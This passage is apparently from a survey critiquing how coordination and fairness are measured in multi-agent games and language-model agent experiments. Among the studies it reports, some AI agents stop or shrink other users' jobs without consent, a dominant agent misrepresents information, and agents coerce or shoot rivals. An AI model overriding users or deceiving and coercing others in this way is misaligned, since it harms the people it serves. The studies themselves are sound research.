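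Results on the other scores go in the same direction but vary in size. On AALT, five learners with memory had a relative change of −79%. On EALT, ten learners with memory were only 9.5% below random, while ten without memory were 92% below. The paper's abstract says the learners scored below chance on every ALT variant, but its results include one exception. Ten agents with memory scored 5% to 7% above random on a version of EALT that squares each window's score. With two runs per configuration, a difference that small could easily be noise.

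The equivalent number of agents comes from an artificial benchmark in which x of the n agents rotate perfectly and the others never reach the jar. CALT is then (x/n)², so n × √CALT recovers x. Ten learners with memory score 2.2 equivalent agents, and ten without memory score 1.3. Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla warn that this figure is not the number of agents that actually alternated. For example, the rotation of ties above has a CALT of 0.125, which converts to 1.06 agents, although no agent ever won alone.

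Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the below-chance scores to "persistent concentration of access", meaning that the same agents keep winning. The EALT scores suggest crowding instead, at least in groups of three and five. A monopoly, in which one agent wins every episode alone, is a more useful comparison than chance, and its EALT would be 1/n, or 0.33 for three agents and 0.20 for five. The learners with memory scored 0.203 and 0.099, and those without it scored 0.200 and 0.087. A group can score lower than a monopoly only if many of its episodes have no exclusive winner.

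### A faster score that loses the order

The researchers' code for the ALT scores checks every episode of every window, so its running time grows with ν × n. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a faster alternative called Rotational Periodicity, which averages two scores for each agent and then averages the results across agents.

The rhythm score uses the agent's mean wait, the average number of episodes between its exclusive wins. Any wait before its first win or after its last also counts. The score is calculated by dividing the smaller of the mean wait and the ideal wait, n − 1, by the larger. The frequency score compares the agent's number of exclusive wins with its equal share, ν/n. It is 1 when they match, falls in proportion to the difference, and reaches 0 when the agent has no wins or at least twice its share.

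Computing Rotational Periodicity takes one pass through the record, so its running time grows with ν + n. For ten agents and 385,281 episodes, it took 0.67 seconds, while an ALT score took about 13 seconds. For an artificial record with 2,000 agents, they took 0.07 and 88 seconds. The researchers also used each score to rank 30 sets of results, 20 from learners and 10 from random agents. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.970 between Rotational Periodicity and CALT, 0.996 with EALT and 0.967 with AALT.

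In their example, the new score falls from 1 for ABABABAB to 0.89 for ABBAABBA. That drop is a side effect of the short record. An agent's waits add up to the number of episodes it did not win, so its mean wait depends almost entirely on how often it won. Reordering the wins changes that mean only by adding or removing a wait at either end of the record. In ABBAABBA, A's waits are 2, 0 and 2, which gives a mean of 4/3 and a rhythm score of 0.75. In AAAABBBB, A's waits are 0, 0, 0 and 4, which gives the ideal mean of 1.

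| Record | CALT | Rotational Periodicity |
|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ABBAABBA | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| AAAABBBB | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| ABBA repeated for 1,000 episodes | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| 500 wins for A, then 500 for B | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Rotational Periodicity gives a perfect score to a run in which B waits 500 episodes for its first win, so it misses the same kind of failure as the payoff scores it was supposed to improve on. Measuring how much the waits vary, as well as their mean, would fix this.

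It probably agrees so well with the ALT scores because the 30 sets of results differ mainly in how many exclusive wins the agents had and how evenly they shared them. The frequency score, which does not measure timing, has the same three correlations on its own. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that giving the rhythm score less weight, or none, leaves the average correlation unchanged. They keep the rhythm score because of the eight-episode example.

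This also limits what we can conclude about order from the Honey-Jar results. The ALT scores can detect badly ordered wins, but a count of exclusive wins would have revealed most of this failure. Shuffling the learners' episodes and recalculating CALT would show how much of the shortfall, if any, comes from the order.

The speed advantage also matters less than it appears to. Neighbouring windows differ by only one episode at each end, so a program can update its counts as the window moves instead of recounting. However long the window is, the program then handles each arrival only twice, once when its episode enters the window and once when it leaves.

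*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* also misreads its own baseline. The Coordination Score for Rotational Periodicity goes from −120% at three agents to −21% at ten. The paper explains that the random baseline improves as groups grow, but its table shows the random score falling from 0.755 at two agents to 0.187 at ten. The gap between the learners and the baseline narrows because both scores approach zero. At ten agents the lowest possible Coordination Score is −23%, so the learners are close to the worst possible result. At three agents the learners scored 0.195 against a random baseline of 0.633, which is 69% lower in the everyday sense, even though the Coordination Score is −120%.

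### Testing the scores without learners

The reasoning would be circular if the only evidence for CALT were that it detects the learners' failure, and the only evidence of that failure were a low CALT. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore tested the ALT scores on sequences they had constructed. Perfectly alternating sequences scored 1 on all six. The scores fell steadily as the researchers excluded more agents, and also as they bunched each agent's wins together while keeping its share of wins constant. The predicted chance level is another check that involves no learning.

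These tests answer the objection for the ALT scores. The evidence for Rotational Periodicity is weaker. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested it on constructed sequences, in which they added collisions to a perfect rotation, gave two agents unequal shares, and made some agents stop winning partway through. But they never bunched the wins while keeping the shares equal, which is where the score breaks down.

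In one constructed test run, three of five agents were idle 90% of the time, and Rotational Periodicity dropped to 0.110, close to the 0.085 of five learners without memory. The researchers see this as consistent with most of the learners having given up competing for exclusive wins. But in the constructed run, the remaining agents take over the idle agents' turns, so one agent wins alone in every episode and Efficiency would be 1, while the learners' Efficiency was only 0.457. Different failures can produce the same score, so a match on one score does not identify the cause.

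### When regular turns matter

The constructed sequences show that the ALT scores measure distance from Perfect Alternation, but they can't show that Perfect Alternation is the right goal. That depends on how much waiting harms the agents.

Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, study a planner who hands out n items a day, one to each of n people. If everyone gets each item once in n days, they all end up with the same bundle. But if one item is a diamond and the rest are stones, somebody must wait until day n for a diamond, which may be too long. If the lesser items are also worth having, the planner can use them to partly make up for the wait. They prove that, for any n, some schedule gives everyone at least one item from the top half within two days, one from the top third within three, and so on. The Honey-Jar Game is the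 diamond case, since an agent that stays back gets nothing.

Equal long-run shares are enough when people can store what they receive, or when the work can wait. Choi and Li give the example of a server whose administrator can delay a job slightly. Regular turns matter more when a long gap does damage that later wins can't repair, or when the interaction might end without warning. For example, if the sequence AAAABBBB stops after four episodes, A has won all four.

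Strict alternation favors the agent that wins first. In ABABABAB, A leads after every odd episode and B never leads, while in ABBAABBA each agent leads at some point. Cookson and colleagues describe a related result for agents who pick from the same set of goods on two days. Reversing the picking order on the second day keeps envy within one good after both days. So if cumulative advantage matters more than waiting time, ABBA may be better, despite its lower CALT.

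Network engineers met this problem long before researchers studied it in the Honey-Jar Game. Wireless stations that share a channel interfere with each other if they transmit at the same time, so each waits for a random interval before transmitting. In many protocols, a station that has just collided waits longer, which can give a recently successful station an advantage. The stations may then get equal shares of the channel over an hour even though one dominates for seconds at a time. Koksal, Kassab and Balakrishnan (2000), in *An Analysis of Short-Term Fairness in Wireless Media Access Protocols*, measured this by calculating fairness inside a window that slides along the record of transmissions. Engineers can choose the window's length to match the longest delay an application can tolerate, which is much shorter for a phone call than for a large download, whereas the ALT scores fix the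 window at n episodes.

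## The El Farol bar and the minority game: correct average attendance, wide swings

Only one agent can win an episode of the Honey-Jar Game outright, but roads, servers and power grids can serve many users at once. Those users coordinate well if the number who turn up stays close to capacity. The standard model of this problem is the El Farol bar, where an evaluator who checks only average attendance can miss a severe failure because packed nights and empty nights cancel out.

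### Arthur's bar

W. Brian Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide independently each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They cannot discuss their plans and know only how many people came in past weeks.

No forecast can be right if everyone shares it, because everyone goes when they all expect a quiet night and nobody goes when they all expect a crowd. Arthur therefore gave each simulated person several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the mirror image of last week around 50". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. After a week with 35 visitors, someone using the first rule expects 35 and goes, while someone using the second expects 65 and stays at home.

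Mean attendance converged to 60 in all of Arthur's experiments, although weekly attendance never settled. He attributed the convergence to feedback. If attendance stayed low for a long time, the rules that forecast low numbers would become the most accurate, so more people would rely on them and go to the bar.

Correct average attendance is weak evidence of skill. Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2004), in *Shedding light on El Farol*, showed that even simple automata with no intelligence reach the right average attendance. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, cite a proof that agents who learn fast and cannot communicate may produce chaotic attendance and poor outcomes while the average still matches the equilibrium.

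Arthur asked what would happen if everyone used the same forecasting rules. Suppose the bar has room for 50 and all 100 people expect this week's attendance to match last week's. They all go after a quiet week and all stay home after a packed one, so attendance alternates between 100 and 0. Mean attendance is exactly 50, but nobody ever enjoys an evening there because the bar is always either overcrowded or empty.

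### What the average leaves out

The next table compares four attendance records for 100 agents and 50 seats. An agent wins by going when at most 50 agents go, or by staying home when more than 50 go. Each winner receives 1 point and each loser −1. The table gives the variance of attendance (its average squared distance from the mean) as a multiple of the variance when agents decide by coin flip.

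| Attendance | Mean | Variance (coin flips = 1) | Nights over capacity | Winners per night | Total payoff per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 every night | 50 | 0 | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Everyone flips a coin | 50 | 1 | 46% | 46 | −8 |
| 90, 10, 90, 10 | 50 | 64 | 50% | 10 | −80 |
| 100, 0, 100, 0 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 0 | −100 |

Mean attendance is the same in every row. The share of nights over capacity is little more informative, since it is nearly the same for coin-flippers, who usually miss the target by a few people, and for a crowd that misses it by 50. Total payoff does distinguish them, because in this symmetric game it equals −2 times the distance between attendance and 50. But it is −80 whether 90 people attend or 10, so it doesn't show whether the bar was too full or too empty.

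### Why shared strategies make a crowd swing

Challet and Zhang reduced the bar problem to the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Players learn only which side won, and they remember the last m results. When m = 3, there are eight possible histories. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each history, so 2⁸ = 256 strategies are possible. Each player draws a few strategies at random at the start, tracks how well each would have done, and plays the one with the best record.

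Challet and Zhang simulated 1,001 players with memories of 6, 8 and 10. The number on each side fluctuated around half in all three cases, but the swings were smaller with longer memories. They pointed out that large swings are wasteful, because more players could have joined the winning side and still won.

Longer memory reduces the swings only up to a point, as Savit, Manuca and Riolo found in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*. They gave 101 players two strategies each and varied how many past rounds the players could remember. With very short memories, attendance swung far more widely than it would have if the players had flipped coins. The swings were smallest at a memory of six rounds, where they were below the coin-flipping level, and slowly grew back towards that level as memory increased further.

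Savit and colleagues divided the variance by the number of players, N, to compare groups of different sizes. This variance per player depended almost entirely on the ratio 2ᵐ/N, the number of possible histories per player, and was lowest when the ratio was about 0.5. With 101 players and a memory of six, the ratio is 64/101, or 0.63. A group of 1,001 would need a memory of about nine to have a ratio near 0.5.

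The wide swings at short memories occur because players reward the same strategies at the same time. The first time a particular history occurs, such as "A, A, B", the strategies have no record for it, so the players split roughly evenly. If A is the minority side, every strategy that recommends A after this history gains a point. The next time the history occurs, a player with two random strategies chooses A unless both recommend B, which happens a quarter of the time. About 75% of the players therefore choose A, and they lose. The strategies that recommend B then gain a point, which restores the balance, so choices at the third occurrence are close to random again.

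With 101 players, a 75% pile-up puts about 76 on one side, whereas coin-flippers usually stay within five or ten of an even split. If every second occurrence of a history caused such a pile-up, the variance would be about 13 times that of coin-flippers. At a fixed short memory, having ten times as many players makes the swings ten times as wide, compared with only about three times for coin-flippers. Longer memories weaken this effect because the players' strategies are no longer a representative sample of all possible strategies, so the players don't react to each result as one crowd.

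Copying a successful player can have the same effect. In one experiment, Challet and Zhang regularly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. When the copies were exact, the population eventually consisted of clones and produced what they called "tremendous waste". The group's swings shrank over time when the researchers instead changed one of the copy's strategies at random.

### Language-model agents sharing a supply

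*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tests large language models on a small version of the bar problem. In each round, three or four agents decide whether to request one unit of a resource such as energy. If the requests exceed the capacity of one or two units, the system overloads and no request succeeds. The agents cannot communicate, but they see the attendance in roughly the last five to ten rounds. The experiment had 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

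Mori and Johnson used capacity-matched random choice as a baseline, in which each agent requests with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Average demand then equals capacity. With four agents and two units, each agent requests with a probability of one half. Three or four agents request in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, so demand exceeds capacity in 31.25% of rounds. Groups of smaller language models overloaded in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger ones in 72.5%.

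Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models reason alike and therefore move together, which is the herding that drives the swings in the minority game. But herding alone cannot explain their highest overload rate, 72.5%. With four agents and two units, an overloaded round has at least three requests, so this rate implies an average of at least 2.175 requests per round. That average exceeds the two units available, so mean attendance would have revealed the problem. Four agents acting independently would reach the same overload rate if each requested 74% of the time.

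The comparison between model sizes is also weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that group size, capacity, personality prompts and the method of adding randomness varied across runs along with model size. They report no confidence intervals or significance tests for the two overload rates. The personality prompts, which gave agents traits such as caution or optimism, had a large effect. Among groups of three larger-model agents sharing one unit, overload ranged from 25% when all were cautious to 89% when all were optimistic, a gap more than three times as large as the one between larger and smaller models.

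Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. They sorted the agents into three behavioural types and classed 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with larger models as "Aggressive". Agents of this type took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. But if the system overloads in 72.5% of rounds and each overload involves at least three of the four agents, agents must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average. The two figures may describe different runs, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

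The models are also old. The smaller ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results cover only these models and prompts, and newer models may behave differently.

Besides overload, Mori and Johnson measured starvation, the longest run of rounds in which an agent obtained nothing. Starvation averaged 73.5 rounds among the agents they call "Conservative", which seldom requested, and three of these agents went 100 rounds without a unit. It averaged 35 rounds among the "Opportunistic" agents, which requested in about 85% of rounds, because the system was so often overloaded. In a capacity-matched random group, an agent's longest wait over 100 rounds would be about 13 rounds with four agents and two units, or about 20 with three agents and one unit. Run length limits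 the comparison, since no agent can starve for more than 30 rounds in a 30-round run.

A low overload rate can even result from starvation, because agents that never request never cause an overload. The Conservative type included 58% of the agents with the cautious prompt, so the 25% overload rate of the all-cautious groups is a good result only if the agents also used the supply.

### When perfect use and overload pay the same

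In this experiment an agent receives 1 point for requesting when demand is within capacity or for staying out when demand exceeds it. Otherwise it receives −1. With three agents and one unit, the totals are:

| Requests | Points to agents that request | Points to agents that stay out | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −3 | −3 | The unit goes to waste |
| 1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | Perfect use |
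| 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | Overload |
| 3 | −3 | none | −3 | Overload |

The group's best possible total in a round is −1, and it gets this total both when one request uses the supply perfectly and when two requests overload it. Payoff and fairness scores can both miss the overload. If one agent requests in each round and the three take turns, each wins once and loses twice over three rounds, for a total of −1. If two agents request in each round and the three take turns staying out, each also totals −1, but the system is overloaded every time and nobody obtains a unit.

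Agents can even earn a higher payoff by overloading the system more often. Mori and Johnson show that three random agents produce the most winners when each requests half the time, which overloads the system in 50% of rounds. Capacity-matched agents request a third of the time and overload it in 25.9% of rounds, but their average total payoff is lower, at −1.67 compared with −1.5. The prompt told the language models to maximise their payoff, so in these runs their instructions conflicted with the standard the researchers used to judge them.

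This conflict does not justify the 72.5% figure. With four agents and two units, the total payoff is 0 when two agents request a unit, −2 when one or three do, and −4 when none or all four do, so it is highest when exactly two agents request a unit. Total payoff therefore reveals overload in one version of the game but not in another, although the rule for each agent is the same.

### A diversity score near its maximum

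If similar reasoning causes overload, a measure of how differently the agents behave should detect the problem. Mori and Johnson calculated such a measure from the correlations between agents' choices:

S = N² / (sum of ρ² over all ordered pairs, including each agent with itself)

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' records of requesting or staying out. It is 1 if they always make the same choice, 0 if their choices are unrelated and −1 if they always make opposite choices. S ranges from 1 to N, and higher values are meant to indicate more diversity.

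The group of three optimistic agents scored 2.98 out of 3, although it overloaded the system in 89% of rounds. A control group of coin-flippers scored only 2.80. Correlation measures only whether agents depart from their usual behaviour at the same time, not how often they request. Three agents that each independently request 80% of the time have no correlation, but they overload a single unit in about 90% of rounds. Mori and Johnson themselves warn that a high score does not show useful diversity.

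The score has two more serious faults. The correlation is undefined for an agent that never changes its choice, so the researchers set it to zero. Three agents that request in every round therefore get the maximum score of 3, though they behave identically. The formula also squares the correlations, so it treats opposite behaviour the same as copying. Three agents that take perfect turns have a correlation of −0.5 with one another and score only 2, which rates them as less diverse than agents in almost permanent overload.

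### Whether stronger models herd more

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) test herding more directly in *Crowded at the Frontier*. They had 11 agents play the minority game for 100 rounds and scored the last 50. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and others the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all with the same prompt and no personalities.

The variance was the same as for coin-flippers when all the agents ran Flash-Lite, and 2.59 times as large when all ran Pro. Average payoff per agent was −0.26 for Flash-Lite and −0.40 for Pro, compared with −0.25 for coin-flippers and −0.09 for the best possible split of five against six.

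A fairly weak tendency to agree accounts for this. If each agent is equally likely to choose either side and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, then

variance relative to coin-flippers = 1 + (N − 1) × ρ

The Pro agents had a correlation of 0.16, which gives a variance 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times that of coin-flippers. In a group of 100, the same correlation would raise this ratio to about 17. Tests on a handful of agents can therefore greatly understate the problem in a large group.

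Chong and colleagues also mixed the two models. A single Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents averaged −0.13 per round, against −0.25 for the others. When six of the 11 agents ran Pro, the Pro agents averaged −0.46 and the Flash-Lite agents −0.13. Six agents that choose the same side are always the majority, so this reversal shows that the Pro agents shared a habit, not that they analyzed the game better. The researchers call the experiment a pilot. It used one pair of models and one prompt, with only two runs each for the all-Pro group and the group with six Pro agents.

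In another version, each agent received a private random number that it could use or ignore. The variance of the group with six Pro agents fell from 1.60 to 1.06 times the coin-flipping level, but the Pro agents still did worse than the others. The all-Flash-Lite group's variance improved from 1.00 to 0.67 times that level. The agents mentioned the number in most of their explanations but seldom used it as a simple coin flip, so it is unclear why their play improved.

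Small models can also herd. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of one small model, qwen2.5:7b, play an El Farol game for 20 rounds. They varied how many of the other agents' past choices each agent could see. More information tended to lower the group's payoff, though not steadily. The agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do, and when many agents avoid the same crowded option at once, they create the next crowd.

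Evidence from one-shot games also counts against a simple rule that larger models coordinate worse. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired copies of the same model in games that reward choosing different actions. Several open-weight models scored close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger commercial model, came close to the best. But each pair had to choose different actions only once, and the researchers did not test the commercial models in larger groups.

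### Steady attendance can also hide a failure

Small swings do not guarantee a good outcome either. Takata and colleagues placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid around a bar that became uncomfortable when 12 or more were inside. Unlike Arthur's visitors, nearby agents could talk to one another. In all ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above the threshold. Attendance this stable would score well on variance, even though the bar stayed crowded. However, the prompt gave the agents no goal, and many of their messages were about enjoying the company, so they may not have regarded the crowding as a failure.

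Attendance can also be exactly right every night because the same people always go. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) uses a common version of the payoffs, which are positive for an uncrowded visit, negative for a crowded one and zero for staying at home. With 50 seats and 100 people, the same 50 going every night while the other 50 stay at home is an equilibrium. Anyone who stopped going would lose a positive payoff, and anyone who started going would make the bar too crowded and get a negative one. Mean attendance is 50, the variance is zero and total payoff is at its maximum, but half the population gets nothing.

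As in the Battle of the Exes, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone goes at random with the same probability. It is fair, but going is then worth no more on average than staying at home, which is worth zero, so on average nobody gains from the bar. A companion paper by Polenakis and colleagues, *AI-Farol* (2026), credits Farago and colleagues with the general result that the equilibria of the original bar problem are either unfair or inefficient. Farago and colleagues also redesigned the game so that several kinds of learning agents, including Q-learners, reached outcomes that were both fair and efficient.

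## Shared-resource experiments: equal shares of too little, and high returns under threat

An overcrowded night at El Farol does no lasting damage, because the bar has just as many seats the following week. But when people take too much from a fishery or pasture, less grows back, and everyone has less to share later. Equality is a poor guide to how well a group manages these common-pool resources, as economists call them, because users who ruin one together can still end up with equal shares.

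### Harvesting apples

In the game that Perolat and colleagues built, agents walk around a grid and pick apples. The chance that an empty spot regrows its apple depends on how many apples remain nearby. It is 10% per step with more than four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A patch that the agents strip completely therefore stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but the agent it hits can't pick apples during that time.

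The researchers tracked total reward, Equality, sustainability and peace. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents harvest. If they harvest at an even rate, it is about 500 when the stock lasts the whole episode and about 250 when it runs out by step 500. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered about and picked the apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and total reward was close to its peak. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map by about the middle of each episode, and both sustainability and total reward collapsed. As in the Honey-Jar Game, learning had left the group worse off than chance, and at the low point the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

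Equality doesn't reliably show such a collapse, because it ignores the size of the totals. Perolat and colleagues used total reward and sustainability to identify this stage, which they call "tragedy".

After about 1,500 episodes, both measures recovered because the agents had learned to shoot each other, at first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful too. With more agents in time-out, fewer harvested, so the apples had time to grow back. Total reward eventually rose slightly above its original level while peace kept falling. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. Someone looking only at total reward would see a full recovery and miss the shooting.

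In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of a territory and harvested there sustainably, while they stripped the rest of the map. It collected more than they did. Walls had a similar effect when every agent had a beam. If a region had only one entrance, the first agent that learned to guard it could take most of the reward for a long time. This problem did show up in the equality score, because the agents' totals diverged.

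### Fishing and grazing with language models

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave language models a similar problem in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can therefore each catch 10 tons a month, because the remaining 50 tons will double back to 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A run lasts at most 12 months, so an agent that takes its sustainable share throughout catches 120 tons. Another version applies the same arithmetic to sheep grazing on a pasture, and a third is about factories polluting a river.

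| Model and setting | Equality | Months survived | Average total per agent (120 is the sustainable maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, fishing | 1.00 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, fishing | 0.97 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, fishing | 0.95 | 9.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o, fishing | 0.98 | 12.0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, fishing | 0.98 | 12.0 | 108.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, grazing | 0.92 | 2.0 | 23.1 |

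The Llama-2-70B agents emptied the lake in the first month. Each took 20 tons, so their Equality score was perfect, but they caught only a sixth of what they could have. On average across all three versions, four models had nearly identical Equality, between 0.910 and 0.914, but the resource lasted 1.0 months with Claude 3 Haiku, 1.1 with GPT-3.5, 3.9 with GPT-4 and 6.9 with Claude 3 Opus.

The simulation may have produced some of this equality. When the agents asked for more fish than the lake held, the simulation distributed the fish one unit at a time, at random, among agents whose requests were not yet filled. Agents that all tried to take everything would end up with similar catches even if none of them intended to share.

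Survival time shows when agents empty the lake, but not when they fish too little. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both kept the lake going for 12 months with an Equality of 0.98, and they differed only in the size of the catch, which was about a third smaller for the GPT-4o agents. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and each average for a single setting covers five runs, so the figures are little guide to current models. They do show that a high Equality score can accompany anything from immediate collapse to nearly full use of the lake.

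Newer models can also leave a resource underused. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that decided where to send their requests. In one condition, all nine saw the same number in their prompts, and in another, each saw a different number. Agents running the model Sol sent almost the same number of requests to one option in both conditions, 160 and 158 out of 216. But groups with different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 for groups with a shared number. As with average attendance at El Farol, the overall share of requests didn't show how well the agents in each group had split between the options.

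Equality is more useful when one agent takes more than the rest. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents, mean Equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72 and survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave one agent more power than the others. The survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the end, dropped by 34.5% under the weakest form of dominance and by 87.3% when the dominant agent could also misrepresent information to the others. Payoffs also became more unequal, so an equality score would have given some warning.

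### Equal distances and missed goals

Agents can put in equal effort without achieving anything. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained agents to move around obstacles so that each reached a different goal. Their fairness score is the mean distance travelled divided by the standard deviation of those distances. It rises as the distances become more alike, whether or not any agent reaches a goal. Three agents that wander equally far and miss every goal would therefore score higher than three that all reach their goals after travelling slightly different distances.

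The experiment compared several ways of assigning goals during training. In an illustrated episode with three agents, the model trained on random assignments had the highest fairness, 6.50, but its agents reached only two of the three goals. A model trained to keep the longest journey short, with an extra reward for fairness, had a fairness of 6.14, and its agents reached all three goals.

This pattern comes from a single episode and doesn't hold in general. Over 100 episodes with three agents, random assignment had the lowest median fairness of the four models. With ten agents it had the highest, but only by 1.32 to 1.30, and it reached 79% of the goals, compared with about 96% for the models trained on fair assignments. It also scored as the fairest on maps crowded with obstacles and walls, again with a much lower success rate. So a less successful model can get the highest fairness score,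 mainly in crowded conditions.

Directly rewarding fairness created another problem. In crowded settings, Aloor and colleagues observed agents loitering near goals to even out the distances they had travelled. Total distance can also be a misleading measure of efficiency. Three agents trained with an older method, the Fair-Efficient Network, travelled a total of 1.52 units, compared with 4.04 for the new method, but the total was lower because only 10% of agents reached a goal.

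### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested recent language models on everyday tasks in which several users share a scarce resource. They compared a single agent acting for all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | What the users share | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per user |
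|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | An overnight budget of AI tokens | Share of the best possible job value | 64% | 30% |
| Code release | Time for tests before a deadline | Share of the best possible release value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Personal assistants | A group food order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the single agent's rate |

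A single agent with access to the same resources did better in every setting, so a better joint pattern was available, and by that standard the teams failed to coordinate. But the single agent could also see every user's request, while the team members had to share information with each other. The comparison alone can't show whether the teams failed because their users wanted different things or because communication failed.

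Further tests point to different causes in different settings. In the personal-assistant tasks, almost every request eventually reached the agent that placed the order, but only 47–67% were in its context when it committed. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without this block.

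Missing information explained less of the failure in the clinic. When the facts arrived over several calls, the responsible agent had all the relevant facts for 57% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book. Clearer instructions, including a rule against passing urgent patients on to alternatives, raised the teams' success to 95%, above that of the single agent. The teams also did better when their agents couldn't message each other but could still read shared patient notes.

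For the research jobs, the main problem was that many agents did nothing. In teams running Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size. When the lead agent was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent.

Paliskara and colleagues also measured how evenly the users' jobs succeeded, using the Jain index. For four users, the index is 1 when all do equally well and 0.25 when only one gets anything. Opus 5 spread success more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models, though its teams achieved only 30% of the possible value across all scenarios. The evenness figures cover only the ten four-user scenarios and exclude episodes in which every user got nothing, so they don't measure how often a team failed completely.

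The total value of completed jobs was misleading in a different way. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes where this happened usually had a higher total value than episodes of the same scenario where it didn't. The researchers used a language model to judge consent and did not check its judgments against human ones. If the judgments are right, the total value can rise when agents override other users.

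### The Tyrant and the coercion index

Agents can also get what they want by threatening to penalise others. *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) examines this in a minimal foraging game where one agent, the "Tyrant", can penalise the others. The group still earns high rewards, and standard metrics barely distinguish it from a symmetric group.

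If the others learn to leave a patch whenever the Tyrant approaches, the Tyrant doesn't have to carry out its threat, and no agent is penalized. The Tyrant collects the food they leave behind, and the group's total may not change. Perolat and colleagues' peace measure wouldn't detect this either, because it counts only agents that have been hit.

Equality falls when a Tyrant uses threats to take a larger share, but not when it dictates where everyone forages and leaves the shares equal. If four agents share 12 apples and each gets 3, Equality is 1. If the Tyrant gets 6 and the others get 2 each, the total is still 12 but Equality falls to 0.75. Equality can also fall without any threat. In one version of the harvesting game that Demir and colleagues use, half of the ten agents earn three times as much per apple as the other half. If all ten pick the same number of apples, Equality is again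 0.75.

The experiment's coercion index tracks how the other agents yield to credible threats. Agents also yield to avoid collisions, so a sound measure has to compare how often they yield when the Tyrant can punish them with how often they yield in the same position when it can't. If they abandon contested food 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the threat raises the rate by 50 percentage points.

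*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) takes its underlying distinction, between communicative and strategic action, from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In its account, people in communicative action coordinate by reaching a mutual understanding, in which they recognise one another's claims about what is true, what is right and what is sincerely meant. Strategic action aims at success instead. Two neighbours might take turns using a well because each accepts the other's reasons or because one has threatened the other, and counting buckets would not show which.

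The foraging game can test only part of this distinction. Agents that learn only from rewards don't exchange reasons, so a symmetric group hasn't reached a reasoned agreement either. A low coercion index would rule out one kind of pressure without showing that the agents had agreed on anything.

### Did the threat cause the compliance?

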